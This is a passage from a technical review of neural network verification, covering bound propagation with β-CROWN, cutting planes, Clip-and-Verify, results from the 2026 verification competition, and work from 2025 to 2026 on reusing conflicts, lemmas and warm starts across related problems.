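Differences in hardware cannot explain the result. Wang and colleagues used one processor core and an RTX 3090, while Jaeckle and colleagues used one GPU and four cores. But Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN on a single core without a GPU. In that setting it averaged 249 seconds on Base, 178 on Wide and 47 on Deep, including timeouts, which is roughly half the combined GNN verifier's times. It timed out on 4%, 4% and 0% of the properties.

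The verifier can also stop early and report the properties it has proved so far. Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and a classifier trained on adversarial examples. Solving the triangle relaxation once per property, with tuned intermediate bounds, proved robustness for 14% of the images and took 40 seconds per image. β-CROWN, with branching, proved it for 70.5%, taking 21 seconds per image on average. Attacks showed that at most 76.5% of the images were robust.

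α,β-CROWN, the tool built on these two methods, won the 2021 verification competition, and later versions added cutting planes, the extra linear constraints described in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022). Akinwande and colleagues still describe bound propagation with branch-and-bound as the state of the art in 2026.

### Why a trained network struggled to beat this

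Neither group ran the bounding GNN and β-CROWN in the same program on the same GPU, so the explanation for the gap is partly inferred.

β-CROWN takes a documented 20 steps per subproblem, compared with 100 for the GNN. Each β-CROWN step also takes less computation, though this is an estimate. A step sends one number per hidden unit backward to compute the bound and one forward to compute its gradient. Over 20 steps, that is 20 numbers per unit in each direction, compared with about 3,300 for the GNN. The published times also suggest that β-CROWN does less work. Dividing its average time on Base by its average of 208,018 subproblems gives about 0.6 milliseconds per subproblem, while the bounding GNN took roughly 18 milliseconds on the full Base benchmark. Different GPUs and batch sizes account for some of this difference.

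Xu and colleagues measured the benefit of large batches directly (see the table of α-CROWN's results). β-CROWN bounded 1,024 subproblems at a time on all three networks, compared with 200 or 300 for the bounding GNN. The GNN's batch size is probably limited because it keeps 32 numbers per hidden unit in memory, though Jaeckle and colleagues do not give this reason.

The dual methods and the bounding GNN start each subproblem from its parent's multipliers, and a verifier that tunes slopes could likewise start from the parent's slopes. In the example, the best slope before the split on relu(x) is 0.25. Starting from that slope with β = 0 gives a bound of −0.25 in both halves, whereas CROWN's default slope of 1 gives −0.75 in one half and −1.75 in the other. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues mention inheriting α or β, so it may not have contributed to their results.

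β-CROWN and the GNN both use inheritance, so it gives β-CROWN no advantage, but it may reduce the value of learning. A trained network is most useful when the starting point is poor, because a good prediction can then replace many steps. If the inherited values are already close to the best ones, a few ordinary gradient steps can be enough. No experiment in these papers tests this explanation.

Unlike the bounding GNN, β-CROWN needs no training. It optimises its slopes and multipliers afresh for each subproblem, so a change of network or dataset cannot make them outdated. Users still have to choose the number of steps and the learning rates, but one choice seems to work widely. Wang and colleagues used the same 20 steps and learning rates on sixteen other networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, including fully connected networks and one with residual connections. They adjusted the batch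 size to the network.

Tuning is also so fast that a learned method of bounding subproblems could save little time. On Deep, β-CROWN averaged 205 subproblems and 6.1 seconds with BaBSR's splits, and 41 subproblems and 5.7 seconds with FSB's. The 164 extra subproblems added only 0.4 seconds, so most of the time probably went into setting up the problem and computing the first bounds.

Training time is an even larger obstacle. With FSB's splits, β-CROWN spent about 5.6 hours on all 300 properties, including the timeouts, so even a learned method that verified every property instantly would save far less than the 72 hours spent training the bounding GNN. On Base, such a method would need to verify about 2,200 properties to save as much time as the training took.

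## 2021 to 2026: tighter relaxations, cutting planes and clipping

By 2021, β-CROWN could bound a subproblem on the Base network in under a millisecond, but it needed about 200,000 subproblems per property on average. Computing each bound faster would reduce the running time only in proportion. Tighter bounds can save more time, because discarding a subproblem also removes everything below it in the search tree. A subproblem that needs ten more levels of splitting can have 1,024 descendants at the bottom level.

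The bounds were loose for two reasons. The first was the triangle relaxation, whose limits Salman and colleagues had measured and called the convex relaxation barrier. The second was that verifiers usually compute intermediate bounds once, for the original problem, so a subproblem twenty splits down the tree still uses triangles computed for the whole input region. β-CROWN's formulas could tighten these bounds in every subproblem, but *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) points out that hidden units outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude and each needs its own bounds. Its example is a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Recomputing that network's intermediate bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem.

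### Relaxing a ReLU together with its inputs

The triangle relaxation treats a ReLU as a function of its input z alone. It ignores the limits on the previous layer's outputs, whose weighted sum is z. Anderson and colleagues (2020) proposed a relaxation that accounts for these limits by using the smallest convex set that contains every allowed combination of the previous layer's outputs and the resulting ReLU output.

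For relu(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, the sum lies in [−2, 2], so the triangle relaxation bounds the output a from above by (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 the true output is 0, but this bound allows 1. The Anderson relaxation adds a ≤ x₁ + 1 and a ≤ x₂ + 1, and the second forces the output to 0 at that point.

In general, the relaxation has one inequality for every subset I of the ReLU's inputs:

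a ≤ bδ + Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − Lⱼ(1 − δ)) for j in I + Σ wⱼUⱼδ for j outside I.

Here w and b are the ReLU's weights and bias, and δ is the phase variable from the mixed-integer formulation, relaxed to take any value between 0 and 1. Lⱼ and Uⱼ are the limits of xⱼ that make wⱼxⱼ smallest and largest. A ReLU in Base's first fully connected layer has 1,024 inputs, so it has about 10^308 of these inequalities.

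There is one inequality for each subset I of the inputs, which is too many for a solver to list. The solver can still find the inequality that a given point violates most in a single pass over the inputs. The right-hand side has one term per input, and each term takes one of two values depending on whether that input is in I. Choosing the smaller value for every input gives the tightest inequality.

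De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, used this fact to build dual solvers for GPUs. Every inequality has a multiplier, and leaving a multiplier at 0 keeps the bound valid, so a solver can ignore almost all of them. Their Active Set solver works as follows:

1. It optimises the multipliers for the ordinary triangle relaxation.
2. At the current minimiser, it finds the most violated inequality for each ReLU and adds its multiplier to the active set.
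3. It continues the ascent with the larger set, then repeats step 2.

Memory use grows with the active set. Their other solver, Saddle Point, uses memory proportional to the size of the network, but it searches a smaller range of multipliers and so may give a looser bound. Both produced better bounds than Gurobi in about a tenth of the time. De Palma and colleagues also found that the relaxation still needs explicit intermediate bounds, without which it can be looser than the triangle relaxation.

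The tighter relaxation takes more time per subproblem, so their verifier starts with looser bounds and switches when it estimates that the extra time will be worthwhile. The approach did not overtake bound propagation. Zhou and colleagues trace the OVAL verifier to this work and to BaDNB. In the 2021 competition, it proved 11 properties in a hard benchmark, also named OVAL, in which at most 29 are true. β-CROWN proved 20 when Zhou and colleagues ran it on newer hardware.

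### Cutting planes in bound propagation

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that every real input satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. General optimisation solvers rely heavily on cuts to avoid branching. For the example network f(x) = relu(2x) − relu(x) + 0.25, with x between −1 and 1, one cut is a ≥ 2b, where a stands for relu(2x) and b for relu(x). It always holds because relu(2x) is twice relu(x). The triangle relaxation reaches its minimum of −0.25 at a = 0 and b = 0.5, which violates this inequality.

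A verifier can add the cut by weak duality, as β-CROWN does with splits. The quantity 2b − a is never positive for a real input, so adding β(2b − a) to the objective, with β ≥ 0, keeps the bound valid. At β = 0.5 the objective becomes

a − b + 0.25 + 0.5(2b − a) = 0.5a + 0.25.

Since a ≥ 0, the bound is 0.25, the true minimum, and the verifier proves the property without splitting.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* describes GCP-CROWN, which extends bound propagation to handle any linear inequality, or cut, over the ReLU inputs, ReLU outputs and phase variables of all layers. During the backward pass, it multiplies the cut's coefficients by β and adds them to the coefficients of the units in the cut. It tunes β and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. Earlier relaxations linked ReLUs only within one layer or two neighbouring ones, and many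 needed a linear-programming solver.

GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a mixed-integer solver with branching switched off. The solver looks for cuts on the CPU while bound propagation handles branches on the GPU, so neither waits for the other. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every property in oval20, the 2020 competition's selection from the OVAL benchmark, with an average time below 5 seconds. β-CROWN had failed to decide a few of these properties within an hour each. On the harder oval21 selection, GCP-CROWN verified twice as many properties as the winner of the 2021 competition.

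### Cuts from the search tree

Cutting planes can come from a mixed-integer solver, but the solver has to load the whole network, which limits it to fairly small ones. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* introduces BICCOS, which gets its cuts from the branch-and-bound search instead.

Suppose the verifier has just discarded a subproblem in which ReLUs 1 and 3 are active and ReLU 2 is inactive. No counterexample has this combination of phases, so the verifier can require

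δ₁ + (1 − δ₂) + δ₃ ≤ 2,

which rules out all three phases occurring together. Real inputs may violate this inequality, but the verifier has already proved the property for them.

This cut alone adds little, because the rest of the tree doesn't contain that combination. BICCOS therefore tries to drop splits that are unnecessary for the proof. If the bound stays positive without the split on ReLU 3, the cut becomes δ₁ + (1 − δ₂) ≤ 1, which also excludes inputs in other branches. Planet had used the same idea for the rules in its SAT solver. BICCOS adds the rule to the relaxation, where it tightens the bounds of subproblems that only partly overlap with it.

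Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on the digit classifier from the β-CROWN experiments. β-CROWN verified 71% of the images, GCP-CROWN with solver cuts 71.5%, and BICCOS 76%, just below the 76.5% upper limit set by attacks.

### Relaxing several ReLUs together

A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the joint behaviour of several ReLUs. In the example, it would place the pair (a, b) on the line a = 2b, so the cut above would be unnecessary. A group of k ReLUs can have 2^k combinations of phases, so verifiers use this approach only for small groups. MN-BaB uses multi-neuron relaxations within branch-and-bound. In the 2022 competition, it proved 19 of the 29 possibly true properties on the hard OVAL benchmark, about as many as β-CROWN proved without these relaxations.

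SDP-CROWN (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) couples all the units in a layer. It is useful when the input region is a ball, which limits the total size of a change, instead of a box, which limits each pixel separately. Suppose the n inputs of a layer's ReLUs lie in a ball of radius r around 0. Each input ranges from −r to r, so the triangles give

relu(z₁) + … + relu(zₙ) ≤ (z₁ + … + zₙ + nr)/2.

However, relu(z) = (z + |z|)/2, and the absolute values of the coordinates of a point in the ball sum to at most √n·r, so the term nr can shrink to √n·r. With 100 ReLUs, the constant part of the bound falls from 50r to 5r.

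SDP-CROWN derives bounds of this kind from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that captures such couplings but is too slow for large networks. It adds only one tunable parameter per layer to bound propagation, and its tests included networks with up to 65,000 neurons.

### Clip-and-Verify

The methods above add constraints to the relaxation but do not change the intermediate bounds. Clip-and-Verify tightens those bounds using information that bound propagation has already produced.

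For every hidden unit z, bound propagation yields a lower and an upper linear function of the network input x, with z between them. A verifier normally uses these functions once, to calculate the limits l and u over the input box. Clip-and-Verify stores them and uses them again in each subproblem:

1. It turns every split into a constraint on the input. If a split requires z ≤ 0, then z's lower function must also be at most 0, because it never exceeds z.
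2. It shrinks the input box to the smallest box that one such constraint allows, and does this for every constraint. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping.
3. It evaluates the stored functions over the smaller box, which gives new limits for all hidden units. In the network mentioned above, this takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.
4. For the units with the highest BaBSR scores, it minimises and maximises the stored functions under the constraints themselves. This is complete clipping.
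5. It computes the final lower bound with the smaller triangles.

The two kinds of clipping can give different results. For example, a network might have inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The verifier has split a ReLU with input x₁ + x₂ + 1 and is working on the inactive half, where x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Another ReLU has input z = −x₁ − x₂ − 0.5.

| Method | Input region | Limits on z | Triangle's error at 0 |
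|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | Both inputs in [−1, 1] | [−2.5, 1.5] | 0.94 |
| Relaxed clipping | Both inputs in [−1, 0] | [−0.5, 1.5] | 0.375 |
| Complete clipping | x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 | [0.5, 1.5] | none, the ReLU is stable |

Relaxed clipping computes the new box with one formula per input. For example, if x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 and both inputs are at least −1, then both are at most 0.

Complete clipping again relies on weak duality. To minimise pᵀx + c over a box with centre x₀ and half-widths ε, subject to gᵀx + h ≤ 0, it maximises

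D(β) = (p + βg)ᵀx₀ − (|p₁ + βg₁|ε₁ + |p₂ + βg₂|ε₂ + …) + c + βh

over β ≥ 0. In the example, D(β) = −2|β − 1| − 0.5 + β. It rises from −2.5 at β = 0 to 0.5 at β = 1 and then falls.

D is piecewise linear, with bends where some pⱼ + βgⱼ is 0. The algorithm sorts the bends and finds the best one, so it needs no gradient steps. The calculation is the same as the greedy solution of the continuous knapsack problem, which fills a bag with divisible goods in order of value per kilogram. With several constraints, the algorithm optimises one multiplier at a time. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, their GPU code took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds with similar errors.

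Every β ≥ 0 gives valid bounds, so a trained model could safely predict the multipliers β, but not l and u. With only one constraint, however, sorting already finds the exact answer in negligible time, so there would be little to gain from prediction.

The verifier can also use the constraints to detect empty subproblems. If the minimum of gᵀx + h over the box is positive, no input satisfies the splits, so the verifier can discard the subproblem without bounding the output.

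When the verifier splits the input region instead of ReLUs, the clipping constraint comes from the final linear lower bound on the output, f(x) ≥ pᵀx + c. The property already holds wherever this bound is at least 0, so only the rest of the box needs more work. The verifier splits the box first and then clips each half with the parent's constraint, which usually removes more than clipping the parent box.

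### Fewer subproblems, but more time on each

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method with input splitting. The table shows the number of subproblems and the total time on three competition benchmarks. The relaxed version clips after splitting.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
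| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Database and video-streaming networks (NN4Sys) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about twenty times as long. On NN4Sys, it halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer overall. The simpler relaxed version was the fastest on two of the three benchmarks.

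Complete clipping helped more on problems with very large search trees. One such problem was proving that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a wide range of states. α,β-CROWN timed out after three days without clipping, but finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. When the problem covered a larger region of states, α,β-CROWN finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems.

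The gains were smaller on image classifiers, where verifiers split ReLUs. The table shows the share of images or properties that each method verified. The last column excludes those with known counterexamples.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard OVAL properties (oval22) | 66.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 convolutional network (CNN-B-Adv) | 47.0% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
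| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 59.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 67.5% | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

The cuts helped much more on the small OVAL networks than on the two residual benchmarks, where BICCOS raised the verified share by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points and clipping raised it by another 3 to 5. On a small vision transformer, which contains functions other than ReLUs, clipping halved the average time but raised the verified share only from 59% to 61%.

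### The yearly competition

α,β-CROWN won every edition of the verification competition from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou and colleagues. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. Kaulen and colleagues note that Clip-and-Verify was new in the winning tool that year.

α,β-CROWN won again in Lisbon in July 2026, with a much closer competitor. The main track had 3,373 properties in 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points. The table uses the results from Ladner and colleagues for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline. The last column counts wrong answers, including claimed counterexamples that the organisers could not confirm.

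| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Vibecheck was a newcomer that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines known techniques, including tuned slopes, a mixed-integer solver and branch-and-bound on a GPU. NeuralSAT dropped to fourth place because penalties reduced its score to 0 on two benchmarks. Without the penalties, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT.

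SuperSimple shows how much branching contributes. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties.

No team mentions trained bounds in its tool description. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, Bright and SuperSimple use bound propagation and tune the slopes with gradient steps. PyRAT and CORA enclose the network's possible values in zonotopes, which are symmetric convex shapes that are easy to pass through linear layers. NNV, n2v and nnenum use related shapes called star sets. NeuralSAT combines such relaxations with clause learning from SAT solvers. Its team cites its own 2026 paper on verification with reinforcement learning, but the tool's listed code version is the same as in 2025, so that work probably didn't affect the result.

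### Which networks are solved and which still time out

A network's number of parameters poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. The table shows the share of properties that α,β-CROWN solved in 2026 on selected benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 100% |
| Image generators joined to a second network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 95% |
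| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 89% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with weights of ±1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62% |

Each of the 186 ACAS Xu properties now takes less than the 116-second limit to solve, whereas Reluplex needed days for some of them. VGG16 is by far the largest network, but its benchmark has only 18 properties, and some of them allow changes to just one pixel. On the traffic-sign networks, the tools found counterexamples to some properties but proved none true.

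Each property in the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks had a limit of 100 seconds. The teams that proposed these benchmarks had removed properties that plain bound propagation could prove, so the percentages describe difficult cases. On the transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had filtered out most properties with known counterexamples, so a false proof there could easily go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong or unconfirmed answers on other benchmarks, and its result on this one needs checking.

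Timeouts also affect research on robust training. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University proposed a 2026 benchmark based on six convolutional classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 timed out, and those runs took about 35 days of computing.

Two of the networks, trained on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2/255, differ only in width. The verifier proved robustness for 66.0% of the images on the narrower network and 60.3% on the wider one. It left 6.6% and 14.3% undecided, respectively, so the true figures could be as high as 72.6% and 74.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier is too slow to settle the question.

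## 2025 to 2026: learning and reuse across related verification problems

The bounding GNN relied on the premise that related problems have related solutions. Related verification problems are common. Finding the largest ε at which a classifier still labels an image correctly means solving a series of problems that differ only in ε, and some methods of training controllers call a verifier hundreds of times. In 2025 and 2026, most work that applied this premise did not learn bounds. Some researchers trained a model to choose splits, some reused facts proved for earlier problems, and some started a solver from the solution of an earlier problem. A bad split only wastes time, but a reused fact that is false for the new problem can lead to a wrong proof.

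### A model trained to choose splits

In *Learning to Split*, Maya Swisa and Guy Katz trained a model to choose splits inside Marabou, a verifier that succeeded Reluplex. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards or penalties for its actions.

For every candidate ReLU, the model receives its limits, its phase and its scores under several hand-written rules. It also receives the depth of the subproblem, the number of splits so far and the number of ReLUs without a fixed phase. From these it selects a ReLU and one of its two phases. When the verifier has finished the part of the search tree below a split, the model incurs a penalty of

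(splits made in that part) / (2^k − 1),

where k is the number of ReLUs without a fixed phase before the split. The denominator is the largest number of splits that part could need. If k is 10 and the verifier makes 50 splits, the penalty is about 0.05. The scaling makes penalties comparable at different depths, but it hides differences near the top of the tree. If k is 100, even a million splits give a penalty below 10^−24, which training can hardly distinguish from 0. The penalty was therefore probably informative only deep in the tree.

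Learning by trial and error alone did not make the verifier faster. Swisa and Katz therefore first trained the model for 5,000 steps on splits chosen by the hand-written rules, then for 40,000 steps in which it increasingly chose the splits itself. Training took about two hours and used about 5% of the properties in each benchmark.

They trained separate models for two tests on the ACAS Xu networks, one with the original safety properties and one with robustness properties of a single network. The table shows the average time, with each timeout counted as an hour, and the number of undecided properties. Polarity splits first on ReLUs whose bounds are balanced around 0, and Pseudo-Impact splits first on those whose earlier splits had the most effect.

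| Splitting rule | 170 safety properties | 2,970 robustness properties |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 693 s, 23 undecided | 328 s, 122 undecided |
| Polarity | 771 s, 27 undecided | 349 s, 144 undecided |
| BaBSR | 776 s, 25 undecided | 377 s, 176 undecided |
| Pseudo-Impact | 1,347 s, 63 undecided | 750 s, 563 undecided |

The trained model was 10% faster than the best hand-written rule on the safety properties and 6% faster on the robustness properties. The largest gain Swisa and Katz report, 56%, is over Pseudo-Impact, the slowest rule. The model needed about 5% more solver iterations than Polarity in both tests, so its advantage came from shorter iterations. They don't explain why the iterations were shorter.

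The gains were small, but the time the model saved compared with Polarity made up for its two hours of training after about 90 safety properties or 350 robustness properties, and both test sets were larger than that. The bounding GNN had recovered only about half of its training time.

However, the baseline, Marabou, was slow. It left 23 of the 170 safety properties undecided after an hour on each, while α,β-CROWN solved every ACAS Xu property in the 2026 competition within 116 seconds. Marabou ran on a single processor, so part of this gap is due to hardware.

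The experiments also provide little evidence about transfer. The safety model was trained on about ten properties, so most of the 45 networks were new to it, but all 45 have the same layers and perform the same task. Swisa and Katz leave transfer to networks of other sizes for future work, although Lu and Kumar's branching GNN had already transferred to other sizes in 2019, on networks similar to the one it was trained on.

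No published work from 2024 to late 2026 appears to train a model that outputs slopes or multipliers for neural network verification. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the slopes in α-CROWN as trainable parameters, but its algorithm tunes them by gradient steps on the problem being verified. Verifiers that learn from examples usually use what they learn to decide how to divide a problem. For example, VeeP, which *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) discusses, uses active learning to break a robustness proof into smaller steps.

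### Conflicts carried from one problem to the next

In automated reasoning, "learned" can also mean "deduced". When a SAT solver reaches a contradiction, it deduces a rule that prevents the same contradiction elsewhere in the search. This is called clause learning. The solver derives the rule by proof, without training data or adjustable parameters, so the rule is as reliable as the solver.

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save conflicts found in one verification problem for use in later ones. A conflict is a combination of ReLU phases that no counterexample can have. Planet and BICCOS already derived rules that exclude such combinations, but used them within one problem.

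They prove that a conflict remains valid for a new property if the network is the same, the new input region lies inside the old one, and every output that violates the new property also violates the old one. Any counterexample to the new property is then also a counterexample to the old one, with the same phases, so those phases cannot contain the conflict.

Take the network f(x) = 1.5 − relu(x) − relu(−2x), with x between −1 and 1. Where relu(x) is active, f(x) = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5, so the verifier records that no counterexample has relu(x) active. The other half contains a counterexample, f(−1) = −0.5, so the property is false. If the user shrinks the region to [−0.5, 0.5], the recorded fact still holds, and the verifier has to check only the inactive half, where f is at least 0.5. If the user enlarges the region to [−2, 2], the recorded fact is false, because f(2) = −0.5.

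The useful conflicts come from problems that ended with a counterexample or a timeout. If the verifier proved the old property, any narrower property also holds and needs no search.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou. A SAT solver holds the inherited conflicts and compares them with the phases of each subproblem. It may find a contradiction, in which case the verifier discards the subproblem, or it may deduce the phase of another ReLU. They tested three tasks:

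- **Finding the largest safe ε.** For 1,000 images of handwritten digits, Marabou narrowed down the largest safe ε by binary search. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images it finished from 160 to 185.
- **Splitting the input region.** They took 491 problems from the training of a neural certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. When a problem timed out, the verifier halved its input region and passed the conflicts on to both halves. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds.
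- **Explaining a classification.** The verifier searched for a small set of pixels that determines how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse. For those, the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, a gain of 0.5%, although the verifier often reached small sets sooner.

In the docking problems, an attempt recorded on average only about eight conflicts, and inherited conflicts discarded a subproblem or fixed a phase fewer than two times per attempt. A few conflicts can therefore save a lot of work if they apply near the top of the search tree.

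Conflicts become unreliable once the network's weights change, because a counterexample to the new network may not be one to the old. Multipliers and splits don't have this problem. Earlier methods for updated networks, such as IVAN, reuse split choices.

### Facts found by trying out phases

A verifier can also look for such facts in advance. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with how to choose splits. FSB tries one split for each candidate ReLU and compares the resulting bounds. Lookahead branching splits both halves again, scores the resulting subproblems, and chooses the ReLU with the best combined score.

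In Marabou, a split that stabilises *a* other ReLUs in one half and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Stabilising nine and one gives 0.8, while five in each half gives 2.3, so for the same total, a more balanced split scores higher. Davis and colleagues looked two levels ahead only during the first five levels or rounds of the search, where a bad split wastes the most work.

Davis and colleagues got their largest gain from lookahead on a benchmark of properties defined by activation patterns, where it raised the number that Marabou with BaBSR solved from 30 to 47 of 235. In their other Marabou comparisons, lookahead's effect ranged from 3 fewer solved properties to 12 more. In α,β-CROWN, with FSB as the baseline, lookahead solved two more properties across six benchmarks and reduced the average time on properties that needed branching by 8% to 22%. The paper lists speed-ups of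 15% to 24%, but several of these percentages don't match the times beside them and seem to be in the wrong rows.

Trying a split on one ReLU can also prove tighter bounds on another ReLU's input. Suppose that input has bounds [−1, 3] before the split, and the two halves give [0.2, 3] and [0.1, 2]. The input must then lie in [0.1, 3], so the second ReLU is active throughout the original subproblem. Davis and colleagues used this deduction in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where they considered it unsound because α-CROWN's bounds can become looser after a split. But looser bounds are still valid, so the smallest interval containing both halves' bounds is valid too.

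*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) proves this for any sound bounding method and uses the deduction in both verifiers. The method fixes each unstable ReLU in each phase and computes quick bounds. If the bounds rule out one phase, the ReLU must be in the other. If fixing one ReLU's phase also determines another's, the verifier records the implication. In the example network f(x) = relu(2x) − relu(x) + 0.25, fixing relu(x) as active makes relu(2x) active too, so the verifier can discard any subproblem with relu(x) active and relu(2x) inactive without computing a bound.

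These implications, called lemmas, also shorten cuts. If a cut excludes the combination of relu(x) active, relu(2x) active and a third ReLU inactive, the verifier can drop relu(2x) because its phase follows from that of relu(x). The shorter cut excludes more subproblems. Each verifier already derived cuts from discarded subproblems, so the table shows what the lemmas added. The last column gives the average number of search states per proved property.

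| Verifier and benchmark | Properties proved, without and with lemmas | Search states, without and with lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99, 124 | 1,724, 795 |
| Marabou, handwritten digits | 102, 137 | 16, 13 |
| Marabou, text classifiers | 242, 266 | 3,983, 2,309 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 (CNN-A-Adv) | 91, 92 | 2,447, 1,583 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 (CNN-A-Mix) | 88, 90 | 4,434, 2,713 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 (CNN-B-Adv) | 95, 97 | 9,096, 2,652 |
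| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131, 135 | 1,684, 1,763 |

Marabou proved up to 34% more properties but found 21 fewer counterexamples on the text classifiers. Davis and Wu attribute the drop in counterexamples to a change in search order. The gains in α,β-CROWN were much smaller. On CNN-B-Adv, the lemmas removed 71% of the search states but only 10% of the running time, although looking for them took just 2% of the time. This is probably because a GPU bounds subproblems in large batches, so removing some of them saves little time.

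So far, each lemma is used only in the problem it was derived for. Davis and Wu suggest reusing lemmas across problems, as Elsaleh and colleagues do with conflicts. An implication that follows only from the input region and the weights, as in the example, holds for every property checked on that region. A verifier that compares an image's correct label with nine wrong ones could then use the same implications in all nine comparisons.

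### Starting a solver from an earlier solution

A solver can also start its search from what it computed for a similar problem, which is called a warm start. Branch-and-bound verifiers already do this within one problem when a subproblem inherits its parent's multipliers. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, tested warm starts from one problem to another. They used SYMPHONY, an open-source mixed-integer solver that can save its search tree and cutting planes.

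The solver can adapt the lower bounds in the saved tree to the new problem. A linear program minimises cᵀx subject to Ax = b and limits on x. Its dual constraints involve A and c but not b, so multipliers that were feasible for the old b remain feasible for a new one. By weak duality, these multipliers give a valid lower bound for the new problem, so the solver need not solve the linear program again. If A changes, this argument fails, and the old bounds and cuts may be invalid.

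Bosman and colleagues compared solving each problem from scratch with starting from a related one, using three small classifiers of handwritten digits, ten images and a one-hour limit. The table shows average times, given as ranges where the test covered several networks.

| What changed | Answers to both problems | From scratch | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Property true | 503 to 730 s | 16 to 83 s |
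| ε | Property false | 142 s | 731 s |
| Image | Mixed | 1,333 to 1,804 s | 65 to 295 s |
| Network | Mixed | 978 s | 350 s |

Warm starts reduced the time by 89% to 97% when ε changed and both properties were true. They also let the solver finish 170 changed-ε problems that had timed out from scratch, in every case by starting from a problem whose property was true. When both properties were false, warm starts made the solver five times slower and helped in only 4 of 120 cases. The solver was already fairly quick on these problems from scratch, and a counterexample doesn't depend on the lower bounds that a saved tree provides.

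Warm starts gave mixed results on changed networks. Of 133 problems, they made 54 faster and 43 slower to solve, and much of the average gain came from problems that had previously timed out.

Bosman and colleagues also note that changing the image or network alters A and may invalidate the saved bounds and cuts, but they don't report comparing the warm-started answers with answers computed from scratch. The times for these changes need that check because a solver that discards a subproblem based on an outdated bound would finish quickly and might be wrong.

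SYMPHONY is also a weak baseline, as they acknowledge. It timed out on 474 of 798 problems when it started from scratch. Warm starts of this kind have less time to save in a verifier that tunes slopes on a GPU, and nobody has yet tested them in one.

### Learned starting points in probabilistic inference

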